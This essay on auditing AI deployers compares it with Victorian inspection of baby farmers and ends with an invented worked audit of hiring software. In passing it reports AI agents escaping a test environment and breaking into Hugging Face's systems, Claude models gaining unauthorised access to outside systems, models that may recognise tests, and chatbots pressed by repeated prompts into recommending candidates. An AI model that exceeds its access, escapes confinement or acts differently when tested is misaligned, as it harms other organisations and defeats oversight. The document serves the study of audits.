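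Thresholds based on the severity of harm leave gaps too. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how AI agents made by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the break-in did not trigger a mandatory report because the law defines these incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

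An authority could learn little from a certificate of good character about how a carer would feed a baby at night. A good test report on a model is similarly limited, because the organisation using the model may run it differently from how it was tested. Anthropic built filters to stop its models helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A certificate that the filters worked would not have revealed this. Anthropic is a developer, but a deployer could make the same mistake.

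Still, a test report can be much better evidence than a vicar's testimonial. Every copy of a model version starts identical, so a test of one copy is good evidence about the others, provided the deployer uses the same version with the same instructions and filters. A vicar who had seen a nurse treat one baby kindly had weaker evidence about how she would treat the next.

### Tests and visits

A carer who expected a visitor could wash the baby first. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

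A test can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything, because the tester may get a different version of the product from the one the public uses. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave wrong or outdated information one time in three.

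Anthropic replied that the testers had worked partly through an API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, adds that the nonprofit had checked Claude's API answers against its website answers and found them comparable. This was the right check, and it makes Anthropic's explanation less likely. But the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot judge how good it was.

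The API may be the more relevant version for an audit of a deployer. A company that built a voter-information service on Claude would normally use the API and might not get the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its own website. Its auditor would have to test the finished service as voters use it.

NPR ran its own test of five chatbots on races in New York. All five at first refused to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them produced lists of candidates for some voters. An auditor who asked only once would have passed all five. An auditor can easily ask a chatbot again in a hundred different ways, but no visitor could have tested a carer like this.

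### Sampling real use

OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters did not use ChatGPT that way. A random sample of real conversations can help settle this kind of dispute. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations over one week. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of US conversations, and made requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002 per cent.

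If the whole sample was American, those percentages represent about 25 and five conversations. A count of five is compatible with a true rate from about a third of the reported rate to more than twice it. The sample also went out of date quickly. Elections or voting were the subject of 0.51 per cent of conversations that week, but more than 5 per cent on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

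These figures describe what people asked, while the nonprofit's test measured whether the answers were right. An auditor could learn both by taking a random sample of real questions and checking the answers.

Auditors need large samples to find rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no dangerous ones. With 30,000 answers, the chance falls to 5 per cent. London's visitors made about that many visits in 1931, but software can draw and sort that many answers in an afternoon. The reviewer, whether human or software, must still be able to recognise a dangerous answer.

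### Passing the work on

Jane Arnold acted as an intermediary between parents and carers who often knew nothing about each other, much as a vendor can between an employer and an AI company.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A deployer that relies on a contractor to set up its system could easily have the same problem.

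A child could be in only one house at a time, so an inspector who found the right house had found the child. A job applicant's data, however, can be in five companies' systems at once, and deleting one copy leaves the other four. Software has one advantage over the notices that carers sent under the Infant Life Protection Act of 1897, which relied on names and addresses that a go-between could invent. A request can carry the same reference number through every system, so an auditor can match one company's records with the next company's.

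### What a deployer gains by cutting corners

A carer who took a premium kept whatever she did not spend on the child. Suppose a vendor charges an employer a flat $5,000 a month to screen job applications and promises that a person will check each of the roughly 1,000 monthly rejections. If each check costs $2, skipping them all saves the vendor $2,000 a month, and the employer sees a plausible list of candidates either way.

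Little direct evidence shows how often AI vendors do this. The vendor's position is also closer to that of a nurse paid weekly than one paid a single premium upfront, because it loses its income if the employer leaves. It therefore has a reason to keep the service running, but as cheaply as the employer will tolerate. If the employer paid $2 for each completed check, the vendor would no longer save money by openly skipping checks, but it could still pay someone to click "approved" a thousand times without doing them.

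### Who the auditor depends on

Victorian carers chose the doctors who certified infants' deaths, and factories in Gujarat chose the auditors who under-reported their pollution. To guard against such conflicts of interest, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

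An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. These reviews concern a developer, but METR is unusually open in them about the terms on which it worked.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that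 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

Anthropic had the right to veto that October review or redact any part of it, and did neither. In November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's stated reason, that the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a useful minimum because readers know that something is missing, but they must still trust METR's judgement of evidence that, in its own words, often had "multiple plausible interpretations".

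*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its co-operation at any time. METR itself had disclosed the social ties.

But METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR evidently does not approve whatever Anthropic writes. It might still hold back in closer cases, since the Gujarat experiment found that the same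 audit firm reported more honestly under better terms.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with using friendly ones. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. That investigation shows how tightly a company can limit what outsiders see. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

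### How much access an auditor needs

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that the law should give auditors access to proprietary information about the data, the model and how the model handles its inputs. Many deployers could not provide all of this because their vendors have not shared it. Whether that matters depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

Goyal and colleagues tested this with simulated auditors, small neural networks each trained to do one auditing task. The researchers varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, from its answers alone to its internal calculations. They also varied how many questions the auditor could ask and how large the auditor's own network was.

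- To measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, asking more questions and using a larger network helped more than seeing inside the model.
- To detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different question, seeing inside the model was decisive.
- To detect lies by a language model, seeing one internal layer made most of the difference.

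Amelia Dyer tried to pass off another baby as a governess's own, but the governess could check for a birthmark. An auditor who sees only the answers a company chooses to pass on may have nothing comparable to check.

The fairness and swapping tasks used small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a commercial hiring tool. The general result is still encouraging for audits of deployers. An employer that rents its software usually cannot show an auditor the model's internals, but it can provide thousands of applications and scores, which are more useful for finding bias.

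### Principals who prefer not to know

Some parents who paid a baby farmer a premium did not want to learn what happened to the child. An employer can also have reason to avoid measuring its hiring software. Some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. A company that has never compared its results for men and women can truthfully say that it knows of no bias. Its lawyers may also advise it to delete old logs, because a rejected applicant could use them in court.

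The person at risk from an AI deployer is in a better position than the infants were. A baby whose mother wanted it gone had nobody to ask questions on its behalf, but a rejected job applicant usually wants to know why she was turned down. If the employer must tell her that software scored her application and must keep the record, she can start an inquiry that the employer would rather avoid.

### What logs can and cannot prove

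A useful log of hiring software would record each application, the model version and instructions, the score, and what the recruiter did next. An auditor could then examine months of conduct that no visitor saw, and count results across all applicants. Nobody kept such a count for Dyer's children. If the old model version is still available, the auditor can also rerun an old application with one detail changed.

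A deployer could alter its log before the auditor arrives, but it can also make such changes detectable. The software computes a short code from each record and combines the codes into one, which an outside witness keeps. If somebody later changes or deletes a record, the combined code no longer matches the witness's copy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) builds an audit method for AI agents partly on records of this kind. The method lets AI gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to refuse must issue the audit opinion.

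The matching code proves only that nobody has changed the records since the witness received the code. It doesn't show whether the entries were true or whether the software logged every event. The method therefore requires each important record to come with a statement of what it covers. If someone has measured how well the auditor's tools detect problems, the audit must also report how often they raise false alarms, because a tool that flags everything would catch every problem.

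Even complete logs help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic first looked for its cybersecurity incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August 2026, while assembling material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with software, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This wider search is reassuring, but the software selected transcripts by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could have missed an incident that left no such signs.

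Privacy also limits logging. Job applications can mention illnesses or a criminal record, and a log creates another copy that someone could steal. In 1871, Daniel Cooper warned that mothers would avoid inspected nurses if officials could learn whose children the nurses had, and job applicants may have similar fears. Auditors can reduce the danger by reading a random sample on the company's premises with the names removed. But to test for bias, they may need each applicant's sex and race, which a cautious employer might never have collected.

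Some harm also happens where the software cannot record it. A log may show that a recruiter clicked "reviewed", but not whether she read the application. It will not show that an interviewer disliked every woman the software recommended.

### Objections

Most software can be corrected and rerun, which is a good reason to regulate most deployers more lightly than people who looked after babies, whose failures could kill a child. A company that finds a fault in its hiring tool, for example, can correct it by the next morning. But rerunning the software may not undo the harm. The applicant may have taken a worse job by then, and a hospital patient whose scan the software misread may have lost months of treatment. Where the harm is hard to undo, finding the fault afterwards comes too late for the first people affected, much as an inquest came too late for the infant who had died.

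Most deployers also have no incentive to do harm comparable to the premium. An employer, for example, gains nothing from rejecting a good candidate. We should therefore expect much less deliberate harm from deployers than from the worst carers, and an audit system built mainly to catch it would waste effort. But much of the harm to infants probably came from ignorance, and deployers can also be careless, if only to save time. Carelessness is easier to correct than deliberate harm because a careless deployer has less reason to hide its logs.

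The most serious objection to audits is their cost to small deployers. A $20,000 audit costs $1 per applicant for a company with 20,000 applicants, but $100 per applicant for a company with 200. Stricter rules closed some American childcare centres, especially in poorer areas. Heavy audit requirements could similarly push careful small firms out of the market or into using AI without telling anyone.

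It would be better for the regulator to ask every deployer for a short notice and require vendors to supply logging as a standard feature. The regulator could then audit a random selection of firms, plus any that attract complaints, and pay for the audits from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Some small firms would still give up, and it would be hard to tell whether they were the careful ones.

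### An audit of one employer

Suppose a retailer uses hiring software that a vendor built on a hosted language model. The software recommends interviewing or rejecting each applicant, and the retailer promises that a recruiter reads every application before rejecting it. The regulator chooses the auditor and pays them a fixed fee. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The retailer received 20,000 applications in the year, but its log contains only 19,000. The log's code matches the witness's copy, so nobody has altered the 19,000 records. All the missing applications came from one shop, where the manager had been ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot that the retailer did not know about.

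Next, the auditor sends 2,000 pairs of made-up applications through the retailer's version of the software. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The recommendation differs in 60 pairs, favouring the man in 33 and the woman in 27. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The log is less reassuring, because the software recommended 43 per cent of men for interview (4,300 of 10,000) but only about 37 per cent of women (3,300 of 9,000), which is 0.85 of the men's rate. The software may be penalising something more common among women, such as a gap in employment, which changing only the name would not reveal. The male and female applicants may also have differed in relevant experience. The auditor cannot distinguish these explanations from the log alone, and would need to run more pairs that differ only in an employment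 gap.

Finally, the auditor draws 300 logged rejections at random. The recruiter never opened the application in 36 of them, or 12 per cent. The share among all logged rejections is probably between 8 and 16 per cent. In another 90 of the 300, the application was open for less than five seconds.

| Claim | Evidence | What the audit supports |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer has listed all its AI systems | Applications received, compared with the log | False: one shop used an unlisted chatbot |
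| A competent person oversees the software | An interview, training records and the power to switch the software off | Supported, if these were in order |
| The software treats men's and women's names alike | 2,000 matched pairs | Supported for the version tested |
| The software recommends men and women equally often | 19,000 logged recommendations | False for the logged applicants; the cause is unclear |
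| A recruiter reads every application before rejecting it | 300 logged rejections | False: recruiters left about one in eight unopened |

The audit does not cover how the retailer treated people in interviews. It also cannot show how the chatbot affected the 1,000 applicants at the one shop unless the manager kept the conversations.

Two months later, the auditor sends the same 2,000 pairs through the software again, without warning. At five cents an application, this costs $200. The recommendation now differs in 140 pairs, and in 100 of those it favours the man. The vendor had switched to a newer model three weeks earlier and had not told the retailer.
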